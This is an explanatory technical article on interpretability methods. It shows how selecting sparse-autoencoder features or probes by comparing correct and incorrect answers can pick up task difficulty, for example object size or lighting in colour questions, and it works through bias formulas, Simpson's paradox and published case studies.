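# When features that separate correct from incorrect answers track task difficulty

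## Activations, features and the problem of difficulty

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its answer from its input. To find the part of a network behind some ability, researchers often sort questions into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, then search the model's internal numbers for something that differs between the two groups. The groups usually differ in difficulty too, so the search can find a marker of easy questions instead of the part behind the ability.

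Suppose a researcher wants to know how a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text and answers in text, identifies colours. She gives it several thousand photographs, asks for the colour of one object in each, such as a car or an umbrella, and marks the answers right or wrong. From the model's tens of thousands of internal features, she picks the one that is most consistently more active when the answer is right. This feature responds to large, well-lit objects whatever their colour, but she could mistake it for a colour feature because it is more active when the model names the colour correctly. The photographs that activate it most include a red bus filling the frame and a blue door in full sun. Those that activate it least include a grey jacket far off at dusk and a green bicycle half behind a hedge.

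Her arithmetic was correct. The model gets the colour of large, well-lit objects right more often, so any feature that tracks size and lighting will be more active on right answers, whether or not it helps the model identify colour. The case is hypothetical, but researchers do use questions like these. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, put questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" to two VLMs, and *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) builds multiple-choice colour questions from GQA, a set of photographs with labelled objects and attributes.

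### From photograph to activation

Most current VLMs join a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of square patches and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each patch. A common version of the encoder CLIP cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel squares, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A connecting layer then converts each patch's vector into a visual token, which is a vector in the same format as the language model's word inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this process for LLaVA, an openly available VLM. The language model passes the visual tokens and the words of the question through a few dozen layers and produces the answer piece by piece.

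An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token or image patch. One photograph yields hundreds of activations at every layer, so a researcher has to decide which to read. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations over all the image tokens at a layer. To look for an object's colour, Veikherman and colleagues read only the tokens whose patches fall inside a box around the object. The choice matters for colour because an average over the whole picture gives far more weight to a bus that covers half the patches than to a collar that covers two.

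Token order also matters. In most current VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, the activations at the visual tokens can therefore carry information only from the image. The activation at a patch on a car is the same whether the question asks for the car's colour or its number of wheels. A feature that a researcher reads from that activation represents information that the model may or may not use later.

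### Features and the tools for working with them

In their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a concept, such as the colour red, as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. The studied concept is the property the researcher wants to locate in the model. In the opening case, it is the colour of the object.

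A feature is a direction in activation space proposed to represent a property. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is another list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number that measures how far the activation extends along the direction. This number is the feature's activation on that patch or token, while "activation" alone means the whole vector. The definition here is looser than that of Barez and colleagues, who reserve "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally matter to it. Much practical work, including any search for features that separate right from wrong answers, starts from candidates that haven't yet been shown to matter causally.

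The obvious candidates would be single neurons, the individual entries of the vector, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things (cellphones and rulers, in one example). Researchers therefore often turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to image patches, the encoding step turns an activation h into feature activations f, and the decoding step turns those back into an approximation ĥ:

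f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE learns the W's and b's, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once, so only a few features are nonzero on any one patch. Each feature has a direction, given by a column of W_dec. In a model of birds, one feature might indicate blue plumage.

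An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, without concept labels, so a unit can represent anything that varies between images and shows up in the activations, including brightness and how much of the frame an object fills. Researchers name the units afterwards, usually from the images that activate them most.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where g turns the result into a prediction, such as the probability that an object is red. Its weights also define a direction, which can serve as a feature. Researchers can fit a probe to any labelled property, including whether the model answered correctly.

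SAEs and probes only read the model. To find out whether a feature does anything, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Rajaram and colleagues, for example, add one constant vector at every image token of a layer and then check whether the model's description of the picture moves towards a different object. Ablation, also called suppression, removes the feature's contribution. For a direction w the formula is

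h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which takes out the part of the activation that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. With an SAE, the researcher lowers one unit's value and decodes. Stevens and colleagues also add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the edited activation differs from the original only in the feature under test.

### Correct answers, difficulty and confounders

The opening case uses a correctness contrast, which compares activations on correctly answered items with activations on wrongly answered items. Each item consists of a photograph, a question about it and the right answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives a simple example from text-only models. It takes an SAE with 24,576 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and correlates each feature with correctness labels. Features can be ranked this way with several formulas, and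 the concern here applies to all of them.

The label "correct" records only that the answer matched, not why. To name a colour correctly, a model has to find the object, have enough of it in view, allow for the lighting, and choose the same word as the person who labelled the photograph. Anything that helps with one of these steps raises the share of correct answers. Much of what helps depends on the photograph and is present whichever model is tested.

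Item difficulty is how likely an item's own properties are to cause a wrong answer. Difficulty can change while the right answer stays the same. For example, Veikherman and colleagues blur or partly cover an object to weaken the visual evidence, or draw a box around it to strengthen the evidence, but the correct answer for a red car's color is still red. Difficulty is also always relative to whoever is answering.

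An item can be difficult for people, for models in general, or for one particular model. People will disagree about a jacket at dusk that could be navy or black, and difficulty for people can be measured by how often they err or contradict each other. If a cyclist's helmet is forty pixels wide in a very large photograph, a person can zoom in and see the colour at once. The same item is hard for models in general, or at least for those that first shrink the picture to a small fixed size, because shrinking leaves almost no information about the helmet's colour. A particular VLM might also answer "yellow" for every banana, including green ones, when other models and every human observer get them right.

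These cases need different treatment. If nobody can tell navy from black in the dusk photograph, a wrong answer there is weak evidence about how the model handles colour. The green banana may be hard for this model because the model relies on what bananas usually look like instead of the colour in the image, and that is a fact about the concept being studied. A researcher who excludes every item that is hard for this model could discard the failures she set out to explain.

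A confounder is a variable that affects both correctness and a feature's activation, so the two can be correlated even if the studied concept plays no role. In the opening case, object size is a confounder because it makes right answers more likely and also affects the feature's activation. Lighting is another confounder. Difficulty summarizes the effect of many such variables on the chance of an error, so one hidden difference in difficulty between the groups can make many features look promising.

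Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give an example with the same structure. An experimenter shows apples to a participant, records brain activity, and looks for a response that represents ripeness. All the apples come from a variety whose red fruit tends to be ripe and whose green fruit is not, so a response that tracks colour will look like one that tracks ripeness. With a variety that can be green when ripe, the experimenter can vary colour and ripeness separately and find that the response carries no information about ripeness when colour is fixed, but still changes with colour when ripeness is fixed. To run this test, the experimenter has to have thought of colour. Pohl and colleagues stress that such tests can mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant variable. For example, a researcher who never records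 object size cannot find out that size produced her result.

### Predicting, representing and using

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse: that it predicts whether an answer is correct, that it represents the concept being studied, and that the model uses it to answer.

A feature predicts correctness on a particular set of items if its activation helps one guess whether the answer will be right. The feature in the opening case meets this definition. Without further work, correctness contrasts establish only statistical claims of this kind.

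To represent colour, a feature has to vary with colour. Pohl and colleagues split the idea of representation into parts that carry over well from brains to networks. One is sensitivity, defined as I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the property s before one sees the response r, and I(s; r) is the amount by which seeing r reduces that uncertainty. The ratio runs from 0, when the response gives no information about the property, to 1, when it determines the property. The other parts are specificity, which means that the response changes mostly when the property does, and invariance, which means that the response stays the same when other things, such as position or lighting, change. The large-object feature does badly on all three. Its activation gives almost no information about whether the bus is red or blue, and it changes with exactly the things that a colour feature should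 ignore.

A real feature for red, by contrast, would fire on red objects and not on blue ones. It could do so whether the model answers correctly or goes on to say "green". Its activation might then differ very little between right and wrong answers, and the comparison that put the size feature at the top of the list could put the red feature near the bottom.

The claim about use is causal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists information and use as separate conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation: the pattern must correlate with the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version that Harding proposed in 2023, in which use is always relative to a task. On that version, a model could use a direction to name colours but not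 to count chairs. Other researchers define "representation" more loosely. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find that some fields apply the word to any internal state that carries information, some require the information to be useful or in a format that later processing could exploit, and some require actual use. They note that a state can hold task-relevant information in an easily readable form and still go unused.

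Much of the confusion arises because information is easy to read from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard review of the method, observes that people take a successful probe as a sign of different things, including that the representation is good and that the information can be extracted. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the objection that correlations are easy to find. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not, on their own, as evidence that the model uses it.

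A model can also use a feature to answer questions about a concept without that feature representing the concept. Suppose the VLM uses a signal for "the object is clearly visible" to choose between reporting the colour it sees and falling back on the usual colour for that kind of object. Ablating the signal would damage the model's colour answers, even though the signal does not represent which colour the object has.

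### What monitoring and repair each need

A feature that predicts correctness may be enough for someone who only wants a warning that an answer is likely to be wrong. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about detecting hidden behaviour in language models, where it is enough that the activations contain the information. For example, a feature that is less active for small, dim objects can provide useful warnings on colour questions. Problems arise if the user believes that this feature, which tracks visibility, measures how well the model recognises colour. If the model calls a large, brightly lit red traffic light green, the feature is fully active and the user gets no warning of what may be the most serious kind of mistake. A change of camera could also make the warnings less reliable, since brighter pictures would raise the feature's activation without necessarily improving the answers.

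To repair an error, a researcher needs to know its cause. Veikherman and colleagues separate errors in which the model never encoded the visual evidence from errors in which it encoded the evidence but failed to use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the first kind requires a better vision encoder, and the second requires changes to how the model finds and uses the evidence it has encoded. A researcher who mistakes the large-object feature for a colour feature can easily choose the wrong repair. She sees that the feature is inactive on wrong answers, concludes that the model failed to encode the colour, and starts retraining the encoder, when the feature was inactive only because the objects were small or badly lit. Steering wouldn't help either, because amplifying a signal for size and light gives the model no information about whether the jacket is navy or black.

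## How features are selected from right and wrong answers

The large-object feature in the opening case topped the list under a procedure that researchers now apply to many abilities. Most versions follow *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied how a language model recognises the names it has facts about. The researchers prompted Gemma 2, a family of openly available language models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They then searched for SAE features that activate on names the model has facts about but not on other names, or the reverse.

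### From questions to a short list

The researcher first asks the model questions and labels its answers as right or wrong. Free-form answers need a rule for what counts as right. Ferrando and colleagues used approximate string matching. For a VLM, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the question, the acceptable answers and the VLM's reply to a second language model, which returns "correct" or "incorrect". In one example, the VLM calls a black cassette player green, and the second model marks the answer incorrect.

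Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. This sharpens the contrast between known and unknown names, but it probably also makes the two groups differ more in whatever makes a name easy, such as fame.

Next, the researcher records activations at a chosen layer and token and encodes them with an SAE. Ferrando and colleagues record them at the last token of each name, at every layer. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) count about 16,000 candidate features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, or more than 400,000 in total. Researchers usually filter the features before ranking them. Ferrando and colleagues drop features that fire on more than 2% of tokens in random text, and *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) requires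 a feature to be active on at least ten samples.

Finally, the researcher scores every remaining feature and keeps the top few. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, then ranked it by the lowest of its four scores. A feature that separates only famous films from obscure ones can't rank near the top this way, but one that tracks fame in all four categories still can.

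In the same paper, Ferrando and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers directly. They used chat versions of the models, left out refusals and read the activation just before the answer. In the smaller model, their top feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732 (AUROC is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance). In ordinary text, the feature fires on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that police had not released a man's condition. The feature is something like a general signal of uncertainty rather than a feature for any particular fact about films or cities.

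### What each score rewards

The simplest score is the mean difference. If ā_j is the average activation of feature j over a group of items, then

d_j = ā_j(correct) − ā_j(incorrect)

The difference between the average activation vectors for correct and incorrect answers is a direction in activation space. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use this direction in *No Answer Needed* to predict success before generation. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that the direction mixes together every property that systematically differs between the two classes. Selecting by mean difference also favors a large gap in average strength, even if a handful of items produce it.

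The t-statistic divides that gap by its standard error:

t_j = d_j / √(s_c²/n_c + s_i²/n_i)

Here s_c and s_i are the feature's standard deviations on correct and incorrect items, and n_c and n_i are the numbers of those items. The score is higher when the feature varies less within each group. It also grows with the number of questions, so a very small difference can produce a high t in a large enough dataset.

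The separation score ignores strength and asks only how often the feature is active. It is the share of correct items on which the feature fires minus the share of incorrect items on which it fires:

s_j = f_j(correct) − f_j(incorrect)

It rewards features that behave like switches. To find features that mark wrong answers, the researcher reverses the sign of any of these scores.

The three formulas can each rank a different feature first. The table shows three invented features scored on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

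| Invented feature | Mean difference | t-statistic | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at strength 1 on 60 correct and 40 incorrect items | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| Fires on every item, averaging 5.0 on correct and 4.5 on incorrect ones (standard deviation 1) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fires at strength 50 on 2 correct items and on no incorrect ones | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

Other studies use other formulas. Cho and colleagues correlate each feature with correctness, and *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) compares four groups of answers sorted by correctness and confidence. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of VLMs on construction-site images, ranks SAE features by AUROC, but for labels such as whether a worker or an excavator is present rather than whether the answer was right. This difference in labels matters more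 than the difference in formulas. None of the formulas includes a term for difficulty.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes all such scores as observational, because they depend only on which activations and outputs occur together. In one of its examples, removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability that the model would complete a sentence with "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

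Searching so many candidates also produces high scores by luck. If none of Gemma 2 2B's roughly 426,000 features were related to correctness, and their t-statistics behaved like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest would still average about 4.7. Researchers can guard against this by testing the selected features on questions they didn't use for the selection. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs, which compares each feature with an artificial copy that has no link of its own to the label.

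Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how much selecting features can exaggerate the separation between classes. They trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of mathematical reasoning. On a measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1, the two classes scored 0.005 across all 16,384 features. The score rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the classes and projected them onto a plane. Even the part of the difference that selection did not create had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Three facts about the text (its length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether it contained a boxed answer) were enough to separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.70, without any activations.

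Fresh questions and knockoffs guard against chance associations, but a feature that tracks difficulty can still pass both checks. If the feature responds to easy items, its association with correct answers is real and will reappear in any new sample with a similar mix of easy and hard items.

### A worked case: code correctness in Gemma-2-2b

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the procedure to programming. They gave Gemma-2-2b the 1,000 short Python problems in the Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP) benchmark. Each prompt contained a task description, three test cases and the line "# Solution:". The model wrote one program per problem at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

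Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They used 50% of the problems to select features, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and 40% for analysis. After removing features that fire often on general text, they searched all 26 layers. They chose features with the highest t-statistics to predict correctness, and features with the highest separation scores to steer the model.

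The top t-statistics were 5.086 for a feature that favours correct programs and 5.680 for one that favours incorrect programs. These are less impressive given that chance alone would produce 4.7 under the simple assumptions above. The paper's formula may also inflate them, because it calculates means and standard deviations over nonzero activations only but divides by the total number of samples. For a feature that fires on one problem in ten, this would make t about three times too large.

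The top separation scores were 0.221 and 0.201, so the best "correct" feature fired on passing problems 22 percentage points more often than on failing ones. The selection set had about 150 passing and 350 failing problems. For a feature that fires on half of all problems, this gives a standard error of roughly 0.05, which would put the top score four and a half standard errors from zero. A search of this size could plausibly produce such a score by chance. The same score would be much stronger evidence of a real difference if the feature fired more rarely.

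The two predictive features each reached an AUROC of about 0.6, which means that each ranks a random failing problem and a random passing one in the right order about 60% of the time. With 400 problems in the analysis set, this is about three standard errors above chance, so the association is probably real, but it is weak.

The paper nevertheless describes error detection as reliable, on the strength of an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are failures) and recall (the share of failures that get flagged) into 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It depends heavily on how common failures are. A rule that predicts failure every time, without looking at the model, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of failures. Its score is therefore

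F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In this study p is 0.701, so the constant rule scores 0.824. The selected feature scores very slightly lower. Its precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 mean that, per 1,000 problems, it flags about 690 of the 701 failures and also about 292 of the 299 successes, assuming the analysis problems had the same pass rate as the whole benchmark. As an alarm for developers, which is one of the uses Tahimic and Cheng suggest, it would go off for almost every problem.

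The feature for correct programs had an F1 of only 0.504, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness. However, always predicting success would score just 0.460, because the model fails more often than it succeeds. Relative to this kind of baseline, the "correct" feature is the better of the two. The difference between the error feature's 0.821 and the correct feature's 0.504 mostly reflects that imbalance.

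The same effect may explain why the F1 for errors climbed to 0.986 as Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature to 1.4, which makes the output more random. They interpret this as a sign that the detector is robust, but the constant rule, which labels every program incorrect, would reach the same score if 97% of the programs failed.

#### Changing the selected features

Tahimic and Cheng then steered the model with the feature that had the highest separation score for correct programs. This fixed 4.04% of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66% of those that had passed. Steering on every problem would therefore lower the pass rate, with about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. Some repairs were genuine. For example, one function that had returned zero for every character in a string counted the characters properly after steering. But the tokens that the feature promotes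 most are spaces, tabs and comment marks, which suggests that the feature has more to do with code layout than with whether the code works.

To test whether the model needs the feature, they edited every weight matrix that writes to the model's running activations so that none could write along the feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had passed. The same edit for a control feature, chosen because it didn't distinguish passing from failing problems, broke 19.0%. The feature clearly matters for something, but the edited model often produced only comments or an empty string. A feature needed to start writing code at all would give this result on easy and hard problems alike. The control feature also came from layer 1 and the selected one from layer 16, so the two differ in more than their link to correctness.

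#### Controls for difficulty

Tahimic and Cheng use several controls, including the filter for general language features, the separate analysis set, the control feature, the range of temperatures and a repeat on the instruction-tuned version of the model, but none of them holds problem difficulty constant. They don't compare passing and failing problems of similar difficulty or check whether the features predict anything beyond what prompt length or other models' success would predict.

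MBPP problems vary enough in difficulty to make this explanation possible. One asks for the volume of a sphere, which takes a single line. Another asks for the path through a grid of numbers with the smallest total, which requires the program to build and compare many partial paths. A feature that responds to grids or long test cases could separate passes from failures with an AUROC of 0.6 without responding to whether the code is correct.

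### Why the reading position matters

Tahimic and Cheng recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before there was any code for the model to judge. Each activation is therefore a function of the prompt x alone, h(x). At temperature 0, the program also depends only on x, and so does its correctness, c(x). Each problem contributes one activation and one label, so the data never contain both a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem.

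Suppose the model fails the grid problem. The task may have many steps and be too hard for most models of its size, or comparable models may solve it routinely and this one never learned the technique. In both cases, the data would contain the same row, with an activation produced by the words of the grid problem and the label "incorrect". A feature that fires there could represent the hard task or the missing skill. The researcher can't tell which from the reading position alone and needs other information, such as how other models do on the same problem.

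Raising the temperature doesn't help if she still reads the activation at the last prompt token. If she samples ten programs for one problem and six pass, all ten share the same activation at that token, so the feature can't rank the six above the four that fail. At best it can track the problem's pass rate, which is one measure of how difficult the problem is for this model.

Reading activations after the answer makes it possible to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) paired a correct and an incorrect program for the same task and read the activation at the end of the prompt that contained the code. Task difficulty can't distinguish the programs in a pair because it is the same for both. At best, the resulting direction picked the correct program out of four in 41–63% of cases,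 depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

Other differences between the programs dominate at this position. The correct program in each pair was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one came from a language model, so the two could differ in style, structure and variable names as well as in the bug. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which a small planted bug was the main difference. On one benchmark, a direction fitted to these pairs distinguished correct from incorrect programs in new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but this didn't carry over to choosing among the benchmark's original candidates. They also found that averaging over the response's tokens worked better on one benchmark, while reading the last token worked better on the other.

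Cho and colleagues read activations while the model is generating because, they reason, prompt tokens reflect how the model processes input and generated tokens reflect how it produces output. On multiple-choice tests, the features they select often relate to structured output. These features could raise the score by helping the model answer in the expected form, without adding knowledge of the subject.

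In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On 1,164 further questions, however, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. So the probe had picked up something besides difficulty, although this test used only 73 pairs. Across questions, a language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe.

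These studies of reading position all used text-only models, but the argument about prompts also applies to VLMs. Here the prompt is a photograph and a question, and at temperature 0 each pair gives one activation and one label, whether the researcher reads at a patch on the object or at the last word of the question. Reading after the answer is a particular problem for colour questions, because the answer is often a single word. If the model tends to say "black" when an object is too dark to make out, a feature for the word "black" will be active on many of the wrong answers. It would look like a colour feature, but its high score would come from the lighting.

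## Why difficulty enters the comparison

The large-object feature and the feature for the word "black" can both score highly because of whatever makes a photograph easy or hard. We can calculate the size of this effect with a few lines of algebra.

### The bias formula

Write a feature's activation on one item as

a = βC + γD + noise

Here C is how strongly the model encodes the studied concept, D is the ease of the item, and β and γ measure how much the feature responds to each. Assume that the noise has the same average on right and wrong answers. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

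d = β(C̄_correct − C̄_incorrect) + γ(D̄_correct − D̄_incorrect)

The researcher wants to estimate the first term, and the second is the bias. If a feature has no connection to the concept, β and the first term are zero, but d is still nonzero whenever γ and the gap in ease are nonzero.

The gap in ease is almost never zero. Let D be the chance that the model answers an item correctly, given the item's properties, and let p be the overall share of correct answers. Then

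D̄_correct − D̄_incorrect = Var(D) / (p(1 − p))

The variance of D is zero only if every item is equally easy. In any ordinary dataset, then, the correctly answered items are easier on average, and a feature stays free of the bias only if it doesn't vary with ease. (SAE activations can't fall below zero, so the straight-line formula is an approximation for them. For a feature that is simply on or off, the firing rate takes the place of a.)

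Other variables can take the place of D, including the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, writes a language model's activation as a similar sum, with one direction for whether an answer is right and another for whether the model, when asked afterwards, judges it to be right. The two usually agree, so Lu looked at cases where they don't. A direction fitted only to correctness labels tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight tests that fitted the direction on mathematics and applied it to questions about film actors, or the reverse. Every question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty can't explain the result.

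### A worked example with 1,000 images

Suppose a VLM names the colour of one object in each of 1,000 images. Half the objects are large and half are small. The model gets 90% of the large objects right and 50% of the small ones. One feature fires on 80% of the large objects and 20% of the small ones. Within each size group, it fires equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
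|---|---|---|
| Large objects | fires on 360 of 450 (80%) | fires on 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Small objects | fires on 50 of 250 (20%) | fires on 50 of 250 (20%) |
| All objects | fires on 410 of 700 (58.6%) | fires on 90 of 300 (30.0%) |

The separation score over all the images is 0.586 − 0.300 = 0.286, but it is zero when computed separately for large objects and for small objects.

If D is 1 for large objects and 0 for small ones, then γ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Large objects make up 64.3% of the correct group (450 of 700) and 16.7% of the incorrect group (50 of 300), a gap of 0.476. Since β is zero, the formula gives the whole score as γ times this gap, or 0.6 × 0.476 = 0.286.

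A standard significance test would still declare it a discovery:

z = 0.286 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/700 + 1/300)) = 0.286 / 0.0345 ≈ 8.3

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population changes, disappears or reverses within subgroups. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the paradox to work by Pearson in 1899 and attributes it to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly spread between the groups. A reversal would be worse for the researcher than a disappearance. Suppose the feature fired on 45 of the 50 large objects the model got wrong and 75 of the 250 small ones, with the column for correct answers unchanged. Within each size group, the feature would then be ten percentage points more common on wrong answers than on correct ones, making it a sign of error. But its overall score would still be +0.186, so she would classify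 it as a sign of success.

The gap in D can also be much larger than 0.476. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about events before a language model's training cutoff with questions about later events. Nearly all the correct answers concern the earlier period, so a classifier trained to detect correctness can succeed by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions from before the cutoff that the model also gets wrong.

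#### Splitting the score into two parts

With real data, nobody knows β and γ in advance, but a researcher can measure how much of an association comes from differences between groups of items. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The covariance between the feature and correctness splits exactly into two parts:

Cov(a, Y) = Cov(E[a|D], E[Y|D]) + E[Cov(a, Y|D)]

The first part comes from differences between levels of D and the second from differences within them. In the example, the first part is 0.06 and the second is zero. Dividing 0.06 by p(1 − p) = 0.21 gives the score of 0.286.

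Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, apply this split to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They edited a step in the reasoning on arithmetic problems and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. For the model GLM-5.3, the answer changed correctly 7.4 percentage points more often on problems the model had originally answered correctly than on all problems. Differences between problems with more and fewer arithmetic operations accounted for 42.8% of that gap. The rest, the within-group part, could reflect kinds of difficulty that the number of operations doesn't capture, or something unrelated to difficulty. The split can't separate these, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unattributed.

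### Larger datasets and longer lists

Collecting more images makes the false finding look stronger. The separation score stays near 0.286, but its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the score goes from about 2.6 standard errors above zero with 100 images to 8.3 with 1,000 and 26 with 10,000. With enough images, a much weaker dependence on size becomes significant too. A feature that fires on 55% of large objects and 45% of small ones scores 0.048, which is 1.4 standard errors above zero with 1,000 images but 14 with 100,000.

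Correcting for the number of features tested, using fresh questions, and using knockoffs all guard only against chance findings. For the roughly 426,000 features in Gemma 2 2B, the usual Bonferroni correction would require a z of about 5.3, and the size feature's z is well above that.

Ranking makes the problem worse because it favours features that respond to something present in every image. Every object has a size and some amount of light on it, but only some objects are red. If 15% of the correctly answered images contain a red object, a feature that fires only on red objects can't score above 0.15, and it would reach 0.15 only if it fired on every red object the model gets right and on none that it gets wrong. The size feature, at 0.286, would still score higher. The best separation score Tahimic and Cheng found for code was 0.221. In the image example, a feature that fires on 73% of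 large objects and 27% of small ones would score about the same without encoding colour.

Two studies of language models show that the ranking rule and the mix of items can largely determine what a search finds. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking SAE features by how often they fire returned only features whose top token was "the". With a different score, between 605 and 1,453 features cleared the threshold in each of four SAEs. The paper kept the top 150 from each and sensibly doesn't treat the fact that they all passed as a result. Guo and colleagues divided their prompts by task, answer and length before fitting probes. When they pooled the prompts instead, most of a typical probe coefficient came from differences between these groups.

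### When size is part of the mechanism

So far, size has been a confounder that affects the feature and the answer separately. In that case, comparing images of the same size removes only the bias.

Size could also cause errors by weakening the model's encoding of colour. A small object covers few patches, so the encoder captures little of its colour and the model has to guess. Suppose a second feature fires exactly when the model has encoded the colour. In the same 1,000 images, it fires for 450 of the large objects and 150 of the small ones. Whatever the object's size, the model is right 96.7% of the time when it has encoded the colour and 30% of the time when it hasn't. These rates give the same overall accuracy as before, 90% for large objects and 50% for small ones.

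This feature has a separation score of 0.762 over all the images. None of the score is spurious, because size affects the answer only through the encoding. Yet the score is only 0.667 among large objects and 0.560 among small ones. Adjusting for size removes the differences in encoding that size produced, which are the reason the model does worse on small objects. Much of the score remains only because the encoding still varies among objects of the same size. If the model encoded the colour of every large object and no small one, there would be no difference in encoding to compare within either size group.

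The loss can be total if the researcher adjusts for difficulty itself and measures it by how often this same model gets an item right over many attempts. The model succeeds on 96.7% of attempts when it has encoded the colour and on 30% when it hasn't. Sorting items by success rate therefore puts every image on which the feature fires in one group and every other image in the other. Within each group the score is zero, although the feature marks the cause of success. Difficulty measured this way is a mediator, which means that it lies on the path from the encoding to the answer. (How to measure difficulty without this problem is a separate matter.)

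As a general rule, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) say in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, a researcher estimating the total effect of one variable on another should adjust for their common causes but not for mediators, the variables through which the effect passes. A variable affected by a mediator is also a bad control, because adjusting for it partly adjusts for the mediator. The model's stated confidence in its colour answer could be such a control.

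*Causal Confirmation Measures* contrasts two medical cases. Kidney stone size affects both which treatment patients receive and how they fare, so treatments should be compared among patients with stones of similar size. But when a treatment works partly by changing blood pressure, the overall comparison is the right one, because grouping patients by their blood pressure would hide part of the benefit.

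#### Why the table can't settle the question

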